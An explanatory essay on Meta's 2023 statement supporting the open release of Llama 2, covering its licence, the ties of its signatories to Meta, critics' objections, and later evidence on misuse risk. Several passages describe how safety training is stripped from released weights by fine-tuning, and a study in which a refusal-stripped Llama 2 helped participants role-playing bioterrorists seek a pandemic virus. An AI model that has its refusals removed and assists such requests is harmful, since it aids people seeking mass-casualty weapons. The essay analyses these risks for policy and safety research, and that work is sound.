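# Meta's July 2023 Statement of Support for Its Open Approach to AI

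## What the statement said and what Meta released with it

On 18 July 2023 Meta, the company that owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, released a family of AI language models called Llama 2 and let almost anyone download them for free. With the release it published a three-sentence "Statement of Support for Meta's Open Approach to Today's AI", with the names of about a hundred supporters from technology companies, investment firms, universities and public policy. The release and the statement are part of a long argument over whether the maker of a powerful AI model should give out copies of it. Copies let outsiders examine and improve the model, but they also put it beyond its maker's control.

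### Weights, and what it means to release them

A language model produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. What it has learned is stored in its weights, the numbers that training adjusts to improve those predictions. The largest Llama 2 model has 70 billion weights. Training is expensive. *Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023), the paper in which Meta's researchers described the models, reports that training the whole family took 3.3 million hours of Nvidia A100 chip time. Copying the finished weights costs almost nothing, and anyone who has them can run the model on their own machines and alter it without the maker knowing.

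A closed model is one whose weights stay private. With ChatGPT, a familiar example, users send text to OpenAI's servers and get text back, so OpenAI can watch for abuse, change the model at any time or end a user's access. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone may download, whatever the licence and whether or not the developer has also published the training data and code. Open source is an older, stricter term for software under a licence that lets anyone use, study, change and share it for any purpose. Meta called Llama 2 open source, and people who maintain the definition of that term objected within days.

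Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a smaller set of data to change its behaviour. Developers routinely do it to fit a model to a particular job, as MIT Technology Review's *The tech industry can't agree on what open-source AI means* (2024) explains, and they don't need the original training data. Safety training is fine-tuning that teaches a model to refuse harmful requests. It changes the same weights as any other training, so someone who has the weights can, at least in principle, train the refusals away.

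### The first LLaMA and its leak

Meta had released the first LLaMA models five months earlier, with tighter restrictions. Meta's *Introducing LLaMA* (2023), published on 24 February, announced four sizes, from 7 to 65 billion weights, under a licence that ruled out commercial use. Meta would decide case by case which researchers could have the models. It already argued, much as it would in July, that few people outside large companies could study such systems, and that this held back work on bias, toxic output and falsehoods.

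Meta's access restrictions held for about a week. On 3 March someone posted a download link on 4chan, an anonymous message board, and copies spread. Vice's *Facebook’s Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online* described it as the first time a major technology firm's proprietary AI model had leaked to the public. Meta did not deny the leak. It defended its policy of sharing with researchers and asked the code-hosting site GitHub to take a copy down. CyberScoop's *Powerful Meta large language model widely available online* quoted Chris Meserole of the Brookings Institution, who thought Meta had landed "in the worst place of all", with a model still fairly closed to the general public but available to any malicious actor who looked for it.

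Three months later, on 6 June 2023, US senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, who led a subcommittee on privacy, technology and the law, wrote to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg. They asked what risk assessment Meta had done before releasing LLaMA, whether it had considered giving researchers access through its own servers instead, and whether it had any policy on when not to release a model publicly. They said LLaMA would write a note posing as someone's son in need of money, while ChatGPT would refuse. According to VentureBeat, Zuckerberg declined to comment but reaffirmed Meta's commitment to an "open science-based approach".

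The letter is fairer to Meta than its reputation as an attack on open models suggests. The senators granted that open access can help outsiders find and fix vulnerabilities, and that it works against the dominance of a few firms. They also noted that criminals had misused ChatGPT, a closed model. That example complicates their case, because it means that misuse alone can't show that open models are more dangerous. The case against open release depends on marginal risk, which is the harm that releasing a model's weights adds beyond what closed models, web search and other existing tools already allow. The senators did not try to measure this risk, but they argued that it was substantial because a company can update a closed model when abuse appears, while released weights stay available to bad actors permanently.

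Meta also differed from its competitors on AI risk. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement calling the risk of human extinction from AI a global priority on a level with pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it. Mobile World Live reported that the organisers made a point of noting that no Meta leaders had signed, and that Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, had recently written that AI researchers mostly greet such "prophecies of doom" with a face palm.

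### The release of 18 July

Llama 2 came in three sizes, with 7, 13 and 70 billion weights, and each size had two versions. The pretrained version was trained only to continue text, on two trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) of publicly available material. Meta then fine-tuned it for conversation, including safety training, to produce Llama 2-Chat. Meta also built a fourth size, with 34 billion weights, but held it back because the team had not had time to red-team it sufficiently, which means deliberately trying to make a model produce output it shouldn't.

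Touvron and colleagues write that annotators began the safety training by writing prompts meant to draw out harmful answers, along with safe answers for the model to imitate. After a few thousand of these, the team moved to comparisons, in which an annotator wrote a hostile prompt, read several of the model's replies and picked the safest. The team used those choices to train a second model to score replies for safety, and then trained Llama 2-Chat towards higher scores. The paper shows the effect on a request for a scam email asking for 10,000 dollars, which is nearly the same request the senators had complained about. An early version of the model writes a plea from a robbed traveller, and the later one refuses.

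Over 350 people joined the red-teaming, including specialists in cybersecurity, election fraud and civil rights. Over several rounds, the average number of prompts per tester per hour that drew a violating answer from the smallest model fell from 1.8 to 0.45. The testers also checked whether the models could help anyone make nuclear, biological, chemical or cyber weapons, and the paper describes its findings on these risks as marginal.

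The safety work went into the chat versions, but Meta also released the pretrained ones. On ToxiGen, an automatic test for hateful language, the pretrained 70-billion-parameter model produced toxic text 24.6 per cent of the time, against 0.01 per cent for its chat counterpart. Touvron and colleagues advised users of the pretrained models to be "particularly cautious" and to do their own tuning. The advice would not stop a developer who chose to ignore it, although a pretrained model is harder to use than a chatbot.

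Meta (2023) announced Llama 2 jointly with Microsoft, its "preferred partner" for the release, and made the models free for research and commercial use. Amazon's cloud service and Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, also offered them. Microsoft applied a content filter by default to the copies on its own cloud service, Azure, but the filter didn't cover copies running elsewhere. Meta also released a Responsible Use Guide, which advises developers on building and testing products, and an Acceptable Use Policy, which lists forbidden uses.

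Meta also had commercial reasons. Axios' *Meta releases latest AI model for commercial use* noted that Meta would earn money from cloud firms selling Llama 2 as a hosted service. MIT Technology Review quoted Zuckerberg telling investors that open software often becomes an industry standard, and that Meta can then more easily build other people's innovations into its own products.

### The three sentences

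The statement, which Meta still hosts on its website, opens with "We support an open innovation approach to AI." The term "open innovation" has no fixed meaning for AI models, and it does not commit the signers to open source in the strict sense or to releasing weights, a word that does not appear in the text. Somebody who favoured sharing research papers and giving selected outsiders access to models could have signed it.

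In the second sentence, the signers explain their support by saying that "responsible and open innovation" gives everyone "a stake in the AI development process" and brings "visibility, scrutiny and trust" to the technology. The claim about scrutiny is the best supported, because a researcher who has a model's weights can probe it in ways that no closed service permits. Visibility is more doubtful in the case of Llama 2, since Meta described its training data only as a new mix of publicly available sources and did not release it. Zuzanna Warso of Open Future, a nonprofit, told MIT Technology Review that it is debatable whether anyone can truly study a model without knowing what went into it. The claim about trust is a prediction about how people will react. The signers do not define "responsible", so a critic of any release could say it failed that condition.

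The signers never claim that openness makes AI safer. A reader may take "scrutiny and trust" to imply it, and perhaps Meta intended that reading.

The last sentence is the only one about an actual product: "Opening today's Llama models will let everyone benefit from this technology." "Everyone" is too strong, because the licence excludes some of the largest companies unless Meta agrees. The word "today's" matters more. It is also in the title, and in its own announcement Meta applied it five times to the AI models or technologies under discussion, which looks deliberate. Those models were some way behind the best. Touvron and colleagues reported that the largest Llama 2 scored 68.9 per cent on MMLU, a broad exam-style test, compared with 70.0 for OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and 86.4 for GPT-4. On a standard programming test the figures were 29.9, 48.1 and 67.0. A signer could consistently have supported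 opening models of that strength and opposed opening much stronger ones.

### "We believe it's safer"

In its announcement, Meta wrote of its open approach, "And we believe it's safer." It gave two reasons. Once the models are released, large numbers of outside programmers and academics can try to break them, and together find and fix faults quickly. Meta's own teams can also learn from how other people use the models and fix vulnerabilities. Here, too, Meta was writing about "today's AI models".

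Touvron and colleagues make a similar but more careful case in the paper. They write that collaboration "will make these models better and safer", but also that open release is a net benefit "when done safely". They also argue that the makers of closed chatbots put a great deal of work into safety training and often don't explain it, so outsiders cannot reproduce it or build on it. Meta hoped that publishing both the method and the models would allow outsiders to do so.

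The idea comes from ordinary software, where many readers of the code find bugs that its programmers missed. More testers will also find more faults in an AI model, but the fixes are less likely to reach everyone who uses it. When programmers fix a flaw in a web browser, users install the new version because they want the protection. A fix to Llama 2 arrives as a new set of weights, and a fraudster who is happy with the old set has no reason to switch. Outside scrutiny should therefore work best for honest developers who want a dependable product, and worst against deliberate misuse, which was the senators' worry. Meta's announcement did not address this difference, and whether outside scrutiny did make the models safer has to be judged from the evidence of later years.

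### The licence, and the quarrel over "open source"

Meta's *Llama 2 Community License Agreement* grants a free right to use, copy, modify and redistribute the models, with three notable limits.

The first concerns size. A company whose products had more than 700 million monthly users in the calendar month before Llama 2's release has no rights under the licence unless Meta grants them "in its sole discretion". OpenUK (2023), a British industry body that joined the statement, read this as a limit that a growing company might one day reach, but a Meta spokesperson told Chan and Hays (2023), in *Meta's new 'open source' Llama 2 AI model isn't so open*, that firms which passed 700 million later could keep using the model freely. The wording supports the spokesperson, because it counts users only in that one month. In practice, the clause was aimed at a few very large existing companies, and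 Chan and Hays named Google, Amazon and Apple as likely ones.

The second limit bars anyone from using Llama 2 or its output to improve any other large language model. A laboratory could not, for instance, train a different model on text that Llama 2 had written. This fits poorly with the promise of shared research, since a safety technique developed with Llama 2's help is most useful if it carries over to other models. Meta's later *Llama 3.1 Community License Agreement* omits the clause.

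The third limit is Meta's *Llama 2 Acceptable Use Policy*, which bans crime, harassment and activities that could kill or injure, including military work, weapons, illegal drugs and the running of critical infrastructure. It also bans deception, including fraud, disinformation, spam, fake reviews and passing off the model's output as human. Developers must tell their users about known dangers. Meta may end the licence of anyone who breaks these terms, who must then delete the models.

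It is unclear how much the list restrains anyone. Meta cannot see what people do with the model on their own computers, so the policy relies on people reporting violations to an email address. Enforcement was also weak at other developers, including those with closed models. Stanford Center for Research on Foundation Models' *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (2024) found that only three of ten leading developers disclosed how they enforced such rules in 2023. The list gives Meta legal grounds to act against a business that publicly violates it, but is of very little use against an anonymous scammer.

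These limits are also why the Open Source Initiative, the nonprofit that has maintained the accepted definition of open source since 1998, rejected Meta's use of the term. In *Meta’s LLaMa license is not Open Source*, published that July, the Initiative welcomed the wider access but wrote that Meta was confusing open source with "resources available to some users under some conditions", and asked it to correct its "misstatement". The 700-million clause breaks the definition's rule against discriminating against persons or groups, and the list of banned uses breaks its rule against discriminating against fields of endeavour. The Initiative defends the second rule even when the banned use is criminal, because no one can foresee what a tool will be good for. It argues that work on controlled substances or critical infrastructure might be highly beneficial, and that even a duty to obey the law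 causes trouble where laws conflict or are unjust.

Stefano Maffulli, the Initiative's director, raised a more practical worry with Chan and Hays. He said a developer who needs Meta's permission is stuck if Meta refuses or no longer exists. The Meta spokesperson replied that this was "a bespoke commercial license" balancing open access with protections against misuse. That is a reasonable defence of the terms, but not of the "open source" label, and it isn't obvious how a size threshold would prevent misuse. The Initiative was plainly right about the label. Even OpenUK wrote on the day of the release that nobody should officially describe Llama 2 as open source.

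Meta continued to use the term "open source". In March 2024 one of its lawyers, Jonathan Torres, told MIT Technology Review that the company supported the Open Source Initiative's effort to define what open source should mean for AI. The Initiative concluded in *Meta’s LLaMa license is still not Open Source* that the licences for the next generation of models were not open source either.

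## Who signed, and what ties they had to Meta

Meta lists 99 people under the statement and gives a job title or an employer for each, but doesn't give their reasons for signing. The table below sorts them by the jobs Meta gives. A few placements are judgement calls, because some of the professors also run companies and some of the professional bodies represent businesses.

| Group | Signatories | Examples |
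|---|---|---|
| Investors | 19 | Andreessen Horowitz (seven people), Y Combinator (three) |
| Chipmakers | 4 | Nvidia, Intel, AMD, Qualcomm (one each) |
| Other companies | 34 | Shopify, IBM, Zoom, Hugging Face, Deutsche Telekom |
| Universities and research institutes | 32 | Berkeley, Harvard, Inria, Indian Institute of Technology Jodhpur |
| Civil-society and professional bodies | 9 | Africa Digital Rights Hub, CIPESA, Internet Society Tanzania |
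| Government | 1 | Omar Sultan Al Olama, United Arab Emirates |

Fifty-seven of the signatories come from business and finance, and a few organisations have several each. Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm in California, has the most, with seven, including both of its founders. Zoom and the start-up investor Y Combinator have three each.

The academics are more spread out geographically, with two at Berkeley, four at Indian institutes, four at French ones and two at the University of Kinshasa. About a dozen of the 99 signatories work in Africa and eight in Latin America, which is unusual for a Silicon Valley product launch. Those in Africa include the heads of two digital-rights groups, Teki Akuetteh of the Africa Digital Rights Hub and Wairagala Wakabi of CIPESA, which works on internet policy in eastern and southern Africa. Al Olama, the Emirati minister of state for artificial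 intelligence, is the only serving minister on the list, and no American, British or EU official signed.

It isn't clear whether people signed for themselves or for their employers. Meta lists individuals, but at least one company, the data seller Defined.ai, announced that it had signed as a firm. Chief executives probably signed for their companies, and professors for themselves.

### Ties that Meta does not mention

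Three of the signatories sat on Meta's board. Meta lists Marc Andreessen under Andreessen Horowitz, Drew Houston as head of the file-storage company Dropbox, and Tony Xu as head of the delivery company DoorDash. Meta's *Form 8-K* (2023), a report to the US Securities and Exchange Commission, records that shareholders elected all three as directors on 31 May, seven weeks before the statement. All three were already directors in January 2022, when Meta (2022) announced Xu's appointment.

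Three of the signatories were Meta directors, a third of its nine-member board. Directors owe a duty to the company's shareholders, so their support for one of its launches has almost no value as outside opinion. Including the directors, ten of the 99 signatories came from firms that a Meta director ran or had co-founded. That doesn't mean the directors told the others to sign. Several of the signatories from Andreessen Horowitz invest in AI for a living, and two of them published their own case for open models in August 2023.

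Others had worked for Facebook, as Meta was called until 2021. Dan Rose, whom Meta lists as chairman of the investment firm Coatue Ventures, was Facebook's vice president of partnerships from 2006 to 2019, according to Claremont McKenna College's *Vulnerable Leadership* (2019). Sam Lessin of Slow Ventures was at Harvard with Mark Zuckerberg. Fortune's *Slow Ventures is raising $275 million across two new funds* (2024) reports that Zuckerberg acquired Lessin's file-sharing start-up in 2010 and that Lessin became an executive at Facebook. Meta does disclose one such tie, listing Elliot Schrage, a policy fellow, as Facebook's former vice president of communications and public policy.

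Sham Kakade, one of the signatories, co-directs Harvard's Kempner Institute, which studies natural and artificial intelligence. According to the institute's *About the Kempner*, Zuckerberg and his wife, Priscilla Chan, founded it with a gift in 2021 and named it after his mother and grandparents. Harvard's engineering school, SEAS, put the gift at $500 million. Most readers would want to know about this tie, but it would be unfair to conclude that Kakade signed because of the money.

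Three of the French signatories have a weaker tie to Meta through PRAIRIE, a Paris research institute to which they belong. Facebook was one of its industry partners, as Institut Pasteur's *Paris-based "PRAIRIE" project selected as an Interdisciplinary Institute of Artificial Intelligence (3IA)* shows. Google, Microsoft and Amazon were also partners, so the partnership gives a researcher little reason to favour Meta.

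The commercial ties are more direct. Meta trained Llama 2 on Nvidia's chips. Hugging Face, whose chief technology officer signed, distributed the models. Qualcomm (2023) announced on its own account that it was working with Meta to run them on phones and laptops that use its chips. Defined.ai called itself Meta's partner. Two other signatories, Edwin Chen of Surge AI and Alexandr Wang of Scale AI, ran companies that sell human-labelled training data, for which a developer like Meta is a natural customer. (Wang later moved to Meta, and Axios' *Scoop* (2026) described his thinking on its newer models, but that can't explain a signature from 2023.)

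At least 18 of the 99 signatories, not counting PRAIRIE and the data-labelling firms, had a documented link to Meta or Zuckerberg through a directorship, a director's firm, a past job, a gift or a business arrangement. The true number is surely higher. PYMNTS, a trade publication on payments and technology, reported at the time that many of the signing firms had partnered with Meta to use its models.

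Meta disclosed some of these ties in general terms. In its announcement, it described its supporters as including companies that had given early feedback and wanted to build products with Llama 2, cloud providers that would offer it, and research institutions already collaborating with Meta. It did not say which signatories fit which description, or that some were Meta directors.

### Reasons the supporters gave

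Durga Malladi, who signed for Qualcomm, argued in its press release that AI will reach the mainstream only if it runs on phones, laptops and cars as well as in data centres. Qualcomm expected on-device AI to protect users' privacy, cost developers much less than relying on cloud services alone, and work even in aeroplane mode. A phone can run a closed model only if the model's maker agrees to put a copy of the weights on it, so Qualcomm, which sells chips for phones, has a strong interest in models that anyone can download.

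Daniela Braga, the founder of Defined.ai, gave reasons similar to those in the statement. In the press release *Defined.ai Partners with Meta to Launch Llama 2* (2023), Braga said that free release would empower developers and bring AI development into the open, "ensuring transparency, accountability, and collective benefit for all". Braga also admitted to being "very proud to have our company logo next to all these tech giants". That association must have mattered to other small firms on the list, which appeared beside Nvidia and IBM at no cost.

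Six weeks later, Andreessen Horowitz made a more ideological case. In *Supporting the Open Source AI Community*, Bornstein and Radovanovic (2023) wrote that AI can "save the world" and that a thriving open source ecosystem is essential to this. They praised small teams for making models cheaper to run and improving understanding of the technology, which is roughly what the statement means by scrutiny. But the projects they admired also included "removing censorship from LLM [large language model] outputs".

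That last item fits badly with the word "responsible" in the statement they had signed. Training out silly refusals improves a product, but the same method also removes the useful ones. The statement was vague enough to accommodate both Meta, which had presented its safety training as part of what made the release responsible, and two supporters who counted undoing such training as progress.

OpenUK, the British industry body, endorsed the statement separately in a press release on 18 July that repeated its three sentences in full. Neither OpenUK nor its chief executive, Amanda Brock, appears on Meta's list. OpenUK's reasons were mostly practical. People who develop technology in the open had lacked language models because training one costs so much. They built on the first LLaMA quickly after it leaked, which OpenUK took as evidence of what openness could achieve. Llama 2's licence made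 such work legitimate, and Brock valued the certainty this gave to anyone who wanted to use the model.

Brock reported that OpenUK's board backed the decision unanimously and called it "a no-brainer", even though OpenUK did not accept that the licence was open source. Brock was fairly relaxed about the 700-million-user limit, calculating that it would affect only services used by more than 13.5 per cent of people online. Governments were struggling to define appropriate uses of AI, and OpenUK also hoped Meta's list of banned uses might influence the regulations they eventually wrote.

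### How much the signatures are worth

It seems fair to dismiss the directors' support as praise from Meta's friends. The companies' support deserves more weight, even when it comes from Meta's suppliers, because a firm that builds on AI models is well placed to judge what a free one is worth. A company's commercial interest in Llama is also decent evidence that Llama was commercially useful. Some companies had tried Llama 2 before the release, and Qualcomm was putting engineers to work on it, a much bigger commitment than signing a statement.

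The statement is much weaker evidence about safety. If a fraudster uses Llama 2 to cheat a pensioner, Qualcomm and Andreessen Horowitz lose nothing, so the signatories with the most to gain from the release had little reason to look hard for such harms. Few signatories had jobs that involved studying misuse. Exceptions included Nikesh Arora, who ran the cybersecurity company Palo Alto Networks, and Luis Ángel Hurtado Razo of the National University of Mexico, who is listed as an expert on disinformation.

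The academics also had an interest in the release, though mostly a scientific one. Very few universities could have paid for the computing used to build Llama 2, so the practical alternative for their researchers was to study such models through a company's service, on its terms. Meta reported more than 100,000 requests from researchers for the first LLaMA. On the day of the statement, it also launched a partnership programme for academics who study how to develop and share language models responsibly. A professor who wanted access had good reason to support the release, and probably sincerely believed it was good for research.

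Reid Hoffman's signature is harder to explain by self-interest. Meta lists him as a partner at the investment firm Greylock, and GeekWire reports that he was an early investor in OpenAI and had co-founded Inflection AI, another AI start-up. A free and capable model from Meta was, if anything, bad for both companies. His other investments may have stood to gain from it, so he was not clearly signing against his own interests, but his signature counts against the idea that Meta simply bought its supporters.

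Support for the release was wide, ranging from chip companies to a digital-rights group in Ghana. It is impossible to say how deep that support went, because Meta published the names of those who agreed but not how many people it had approached or how many declined. A company of its size could probably find a hundred prominent supporters for almost any free product. The signatures also can't establish that open models receive useful scrutiny or earn public trust.

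### Who did not sign

According to the jobs Meta listed, nobody who signed worked at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft or Amazon. Fraser Kelton, an investor at Spark Capital, had been OpenAI's head of product. Hoffman was not a Microsoft employee, but he was on its board when he signed. Reuters' *LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman to step down from Microsoft's board* (2026) dates his seat to 2017. He had also sat on OpenAI's board until March 2023, when he resigned over possible conflicts with his other AI interests.

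These companies were absent for different reasons. OpenAI disagreed with Meta in principle. It had once released models openly but later stopped, and Confino (2023), in *Mark Zuckerberg just made Meta’s A.I. models open source*, recalled its explanation that open release was "just not wise". Microsoft and Amazon both offered Llama 2 to their cloud customers, and Meta wrote in its announcement that it and Microsoft were together "supporting an open approach". Microsoft was also OpenAI's main backer, which may be why none of its executives signed.

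No AI safety organisation appears on the list either. Meta's supporters endorsed openness, whereas the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* warned of extinction risk from AI in general. A saved copy of that statement shows that Microsoft's chief technology officer and chief scientific officer signed it, as did the heads of the leading closed developers.

The two camps overlapped somewhat, however. Lex Fridman, an MIT research scientist who hosts a popular podcast, signed both Meta's statement and the one on extinction, as did Josh Wolfe of the investment firm Lux Capital. Felix Juefei Xu, a research scientist at Meta AI, signed the one on extinction. Signing both was not contradictory, since Meta had asked its supporters only about "today's" models. The list doesn't show how many supporters would have wanted Meta to stop releasing weights at some level of capability.

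## The objections from AI safety advocates, and the evidence since

On 29 September 2023, ten weeks after Meta published its statement, protesters gathered outside the company's San Francisco office to demand that it stop releasing model weights. They called the practice "irreversible proliferation", and IEEE Spectrum used the phrase in the headline of its report (excerpted in beSpacific's *Protesters Decry Meta’s “Irreversible Proliferation” of AI*). The organiser, Holly Elmore, argued in the press release (insideHPC's *Protestors to Meta AI*, 2023) that nobody can recall weights once they are released, even if the model proves unsafe, much as the two senators had argued in June. She wanted governments to regulate AI as they regulate medicines and aircraft, so that a model has to be safe before its release.

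### The case against release

Critics are right that a model can't be recalled once its weights are public, as Meta had seen when the first LLaMA leaked. But this is true of every released model, including harmless ones. It counts against a particular release only if the model is dangerous, if somebody could make it dangerous, or if releasing it commits Meta to releasing later models that will be dangerous.

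People sympathetic to the protest disagreed about whether to argue that Meta's existing models were dangerous or that later ones might be. *Protest against Meta's irreversible proliferation (Sept 29, San Francisco)* (Elmore, 2023), the call to attend, described Meta's models as "fundamentally unsafe". Richard Ngo, an AI researcher then at OpenAI, replied in the comments that existing models were nowhere near as dangerous as most safety advocates feared future ones would be. Ngo expected the Llama models released so far to do more good than harm, and advised the protesters to oppose the policy of releasing weights because of what later models might do. Elmore answered that the models were already unsafe and that later ones would be worse. Another commenter, Matthew Barnett, did not think Llama was dangerous but planned to attend, arguing that a single biological attack using a later open model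 would probably wipe out all the gains from Meta's releases.

Ngo's version seems the stronger one, and it hardly conflicts with a statement about "today's" models.

In *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) granted that openness had done more good than harm for most software and most AI so far, and that existing models arguably fell short of the most extreme risks. They were concerned about future models that could help someone build a biological weapon or attack critical infrastructure. Openness in ordinary software usually helps defenders more than attackers, but they expected the reverse for very capable models. People with the weights can remove a model's safeguards and train it in new dangerous skills, and openness exposes weaknesses that attackers would otherwise have missed. Research into a model's flaws is slow and expensive, fixes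 are often difficult, and malicious users can ignore the fixes.

They concluded that some future models would be too risky to open, "at least initially", but might become safe to open as society's defences improved. Until then, a developer could release a model in stages or give outside researchers and auditors controlled access. This would preserve some of the benefits of openness, though a company that chooses its own auditors can exclude hostile ones.

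The critics were right that Llama 2's safety training was cheap to remove. Researchers, including Gopal, Helm-Burger and colleagues (2023), found this in *Will releasing the weights of future large language models grant widespread access*.

### The replies, and a test for marginal risk

On 31 October 2023 Mozilla published its *Joint Statement on AI Safety and Openness*, which Yann LeCun of Meta signed. The signatories accepted that people can abuse open models, a concession Meta's supporters had not made in July. The signatories replied that the same is true of closed models, and argued that public access and scrutiny make technology safer. The reply is fair, but it doesn't help anyone estimate the marginal risk of a given model.

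*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) proposed six steps for assessing marginal risk, borrowed from the way security engineers analyse threats, and applied them to two cases. Its 25 authors included Joelle Pineau of Meta and Stefano Maffulli, who had criticised Meta's licence.

| Step | Finding software flaws automatically | Making sexual images of real people without consent |
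|---|---|---|
| 1. Identify the threat: who would do what, and with what resources | Hackers, from individuals to states | Individuals and online groups who target acquaintances or public figures |
| 2. Establish the risk that exists without open models | Attackers have long had automated tools | Photoshop and face-swapping tools came first |
| 3. Establish the existing defences | Defenders use the same tools, layer their protections and pay people who report flaws | Platforms can take images down, but the software is already widespread |
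| 4. Look for evidence that open models add risk | The authors knew of no successful malicious use | Open models let non-experts target specific people, and there are real victims |
| 5. Ask how easily society can defend against the added risk | AI also helps defenders | Defence is hard, because the models run on ordinary phones and laptops |
| 6. State the uncertainties and assumptions | Defenders must keep their better access to good tools | Safeguards on future models won't affect those already released |

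Kapoor and colleagues judged the marginal risk of open models to be low for finding software flaws but considerable for sexual images, so it is probably a mistake to call them safe or unsafe in general. They also wanted analysts to compare open release with closed services as they actually operate, since the safeguards on closed models can fail too.

When they applied the test to seven published studies of misuse, they found six incomplete. They noted that an incomplete study may still be right, but it can't show by itself that open models have made society less safe. According to *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), most evaluations still don't compare models systematically with existing tools and closed models.

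A safety advocate could reasonably object that the test suits harms that build up gradually, because good evidence of a catastrophic misuse at step four would come after the weights had been released, too late to be of use. Step six allows forecasts, but Kapoor and colleagues acknowledged that their framework can't account for risks nobody has thought of and doesn't weigh benefits against risks. They also set aside scenarios in which AI systems take over, which worry many safety advocates most.

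The US government reached a position close to that of Kapoor and colleagues. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required the Commerce Department to report on open weights, and its National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) published the report, *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*, in July 2024. NTIA found too little evidence either to justify restrictions at that point or to rule them out permanently. It recommended that the government monitor the risks and prepare to act if they grew. Meta avoided the restrictions it opposed, but Seger and colleagues could have accepted much of the report's reasoning.

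### A worked example: Llama 2 and pandemic viruses

The study by Gopal and colleagues shows how much depends on the comparison. They recruited 17 people around Boston, from novices to graduate students in biology, and asked them to play a bioterrorist who was open about wanting to obtain a historical pandemic virus. Each had one to three hours with two versions of the largest Llama 2 model: Meta's chat version and one that other developers had retrained to remove its refusals. Participants could also search the web. The researchers then checked the chat logs against a private list of the information a real attacker would need.

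Meta's version almost always refused openly malicious requests, while the altered version nearly always tried to help. No participant obtained everything on the list, though one came close. All but one participant reported that the altered version was much more helpful than Meta's.

This is good evidence that safety training protects very little once the weights are public, but poor evidence of marginal risk. The study had no group that used only the web, so there is no way to tell how much of the participants' progress came from Llama 2 and how much they would have made with a search engine. The researchers noted that enough information was already available online and in scientific papers for somebody with the right skills. Kapoor and colleagues, who included this study among their seven, marked evidence of marginal risk as absent. They also cited two studies from early 2024 which found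 that language models did not significantly improve access to such information compared with the internet.

Gopal and colleagues had a partial answer, which was that their argument concerned future models. They used obviously malicious requests so that Llama 2's refusals would stand in for the near-perfect safeguards a later model might have. If a later model knows much more and its safeguards can be removed as easily, the danger grows, even though the experiment measured little of it. This extrapolation is sensible, but settling it would require running the web-only comparison on the later model. The two reassuring studies have the same limitation, since they tested models that are now long out of date.

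### What the weights reveal

Gopal and colleagues could run their experiment only because Meta had released the weights. In that respect, the critics' work supports the 2023 statement's claim that openness brings "visibility" and "scrutiny". Kapoor and colleagues list other research that needs weights, including studies of a model's internal workings and security. A released model also stays available, so another team can repeat an experiment years later, whereas developers of closed models regularly retire them.

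But nobody can tell from the weights what text the developer collected, who labelled it, or how much energy the training used. Without the training data, researchers can't properly trace a model's biases to their source, or check whether that data included the questions from a test on which the model scored well. The weights also don't show how people use the model, whereas the maker of a closed model can monitor its use if it chooses to.

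The Foundation Model Transparency Index, run by researchers at Stanford and other universities, measures much of what releasing a model's weights doesn't reveal. It scores developers out of 100 on what they disclose about how they build their models, what the models can do and how people use them. Meta ranked first of ten developers in October 2023, with 54 points for Llama 2, and its score rose to 60 in May 2024. In December 2025 it fell to 31, behind Anthropic with 46 and OpenAI with 35, both of which sell mainly closed models. The researchers had revised their criteria by then, so the scores aren't strictly comparable over time, but that doesn't explain why Meta ranked below closed rivals on the same test.

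This counts against the claim about visibility, since Meta could release its weights and still disclose less about its work than companies that kept their weights private.

### Safeguards that survive release

For two years, the critics' point that safety training can be removed had no good answer. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) offered a partial one in *Deep Ignorance*. They filtered text related to biological threats out of the training data to try to keep a model from learning dangerous material.

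The researchers trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on filtered and unfiltered data. The filtering took less than one per cent of total computing. They then tried to restore the missing knowledge by training the filtered models further on biothreat-related text, and the models resisted up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens of it. That was more than ten times better than safeguards added after training, and the researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities.

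This result strengthens the case for open release by answering the objection that anyone with the weights can remove every safeguard, but it has limits. A filtered model could still use dangerous information supplied to it, for example through a search tool. The models were also small, a tenth the size of the largest Llama 2, and larger ones may be able to infer more of what was filtered out. Filtering suits knowledge found in a fairly narrow set of documents, and it would probably work much less well for hacking, which draws on the same understanding of code that makes a model useful to programmers.

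### How far open models trail in hacking

Hacking is also where the facts have changed most since Kapoor and colleagues rated the marginal risk low. The research group Epoch AI combines the results of several cybersecurity tests into one score. In October 2026, Barry reported in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that the best open-weight model, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, had matched the best closed models from six to seven months earlier. Mantell and Stewart (2026) give GLM-5.3's score as 160 in *The Epoch Brief*. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 had scored 157 in March and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview 165 in April, and by October the leading closed models had reached 171. Some of these scores are based on only a few tests.

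The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) reached a similar figure with its own tests. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, compared models on 70 short tasks and on simulated attacks against whole networks, one of which would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2, the predecessor of GLM-5.3, trailed the frontier by four months on the short tasks and by just under seven on the simulated attacks. Through most of 2025 the institute had measured a gap of six to ten months. The lag in general abilities is shorter. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, put it at 93 days on 3 December 2026 for Kimi K3.1 Pro, another Chinese model.

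Both sides can cite the lag between closed and open models. It gives defenders time to repair their systems with the best closed models before similar abilities become available to everybody. Anthropic did something like the staged release that Seger and colleagues recommended when it gave Mythos Preview only to selected defenders in April 2026. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that these defenders found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. But the head start was short. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 in August and, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), planned to hold back the weights for only two weeks of safety work.

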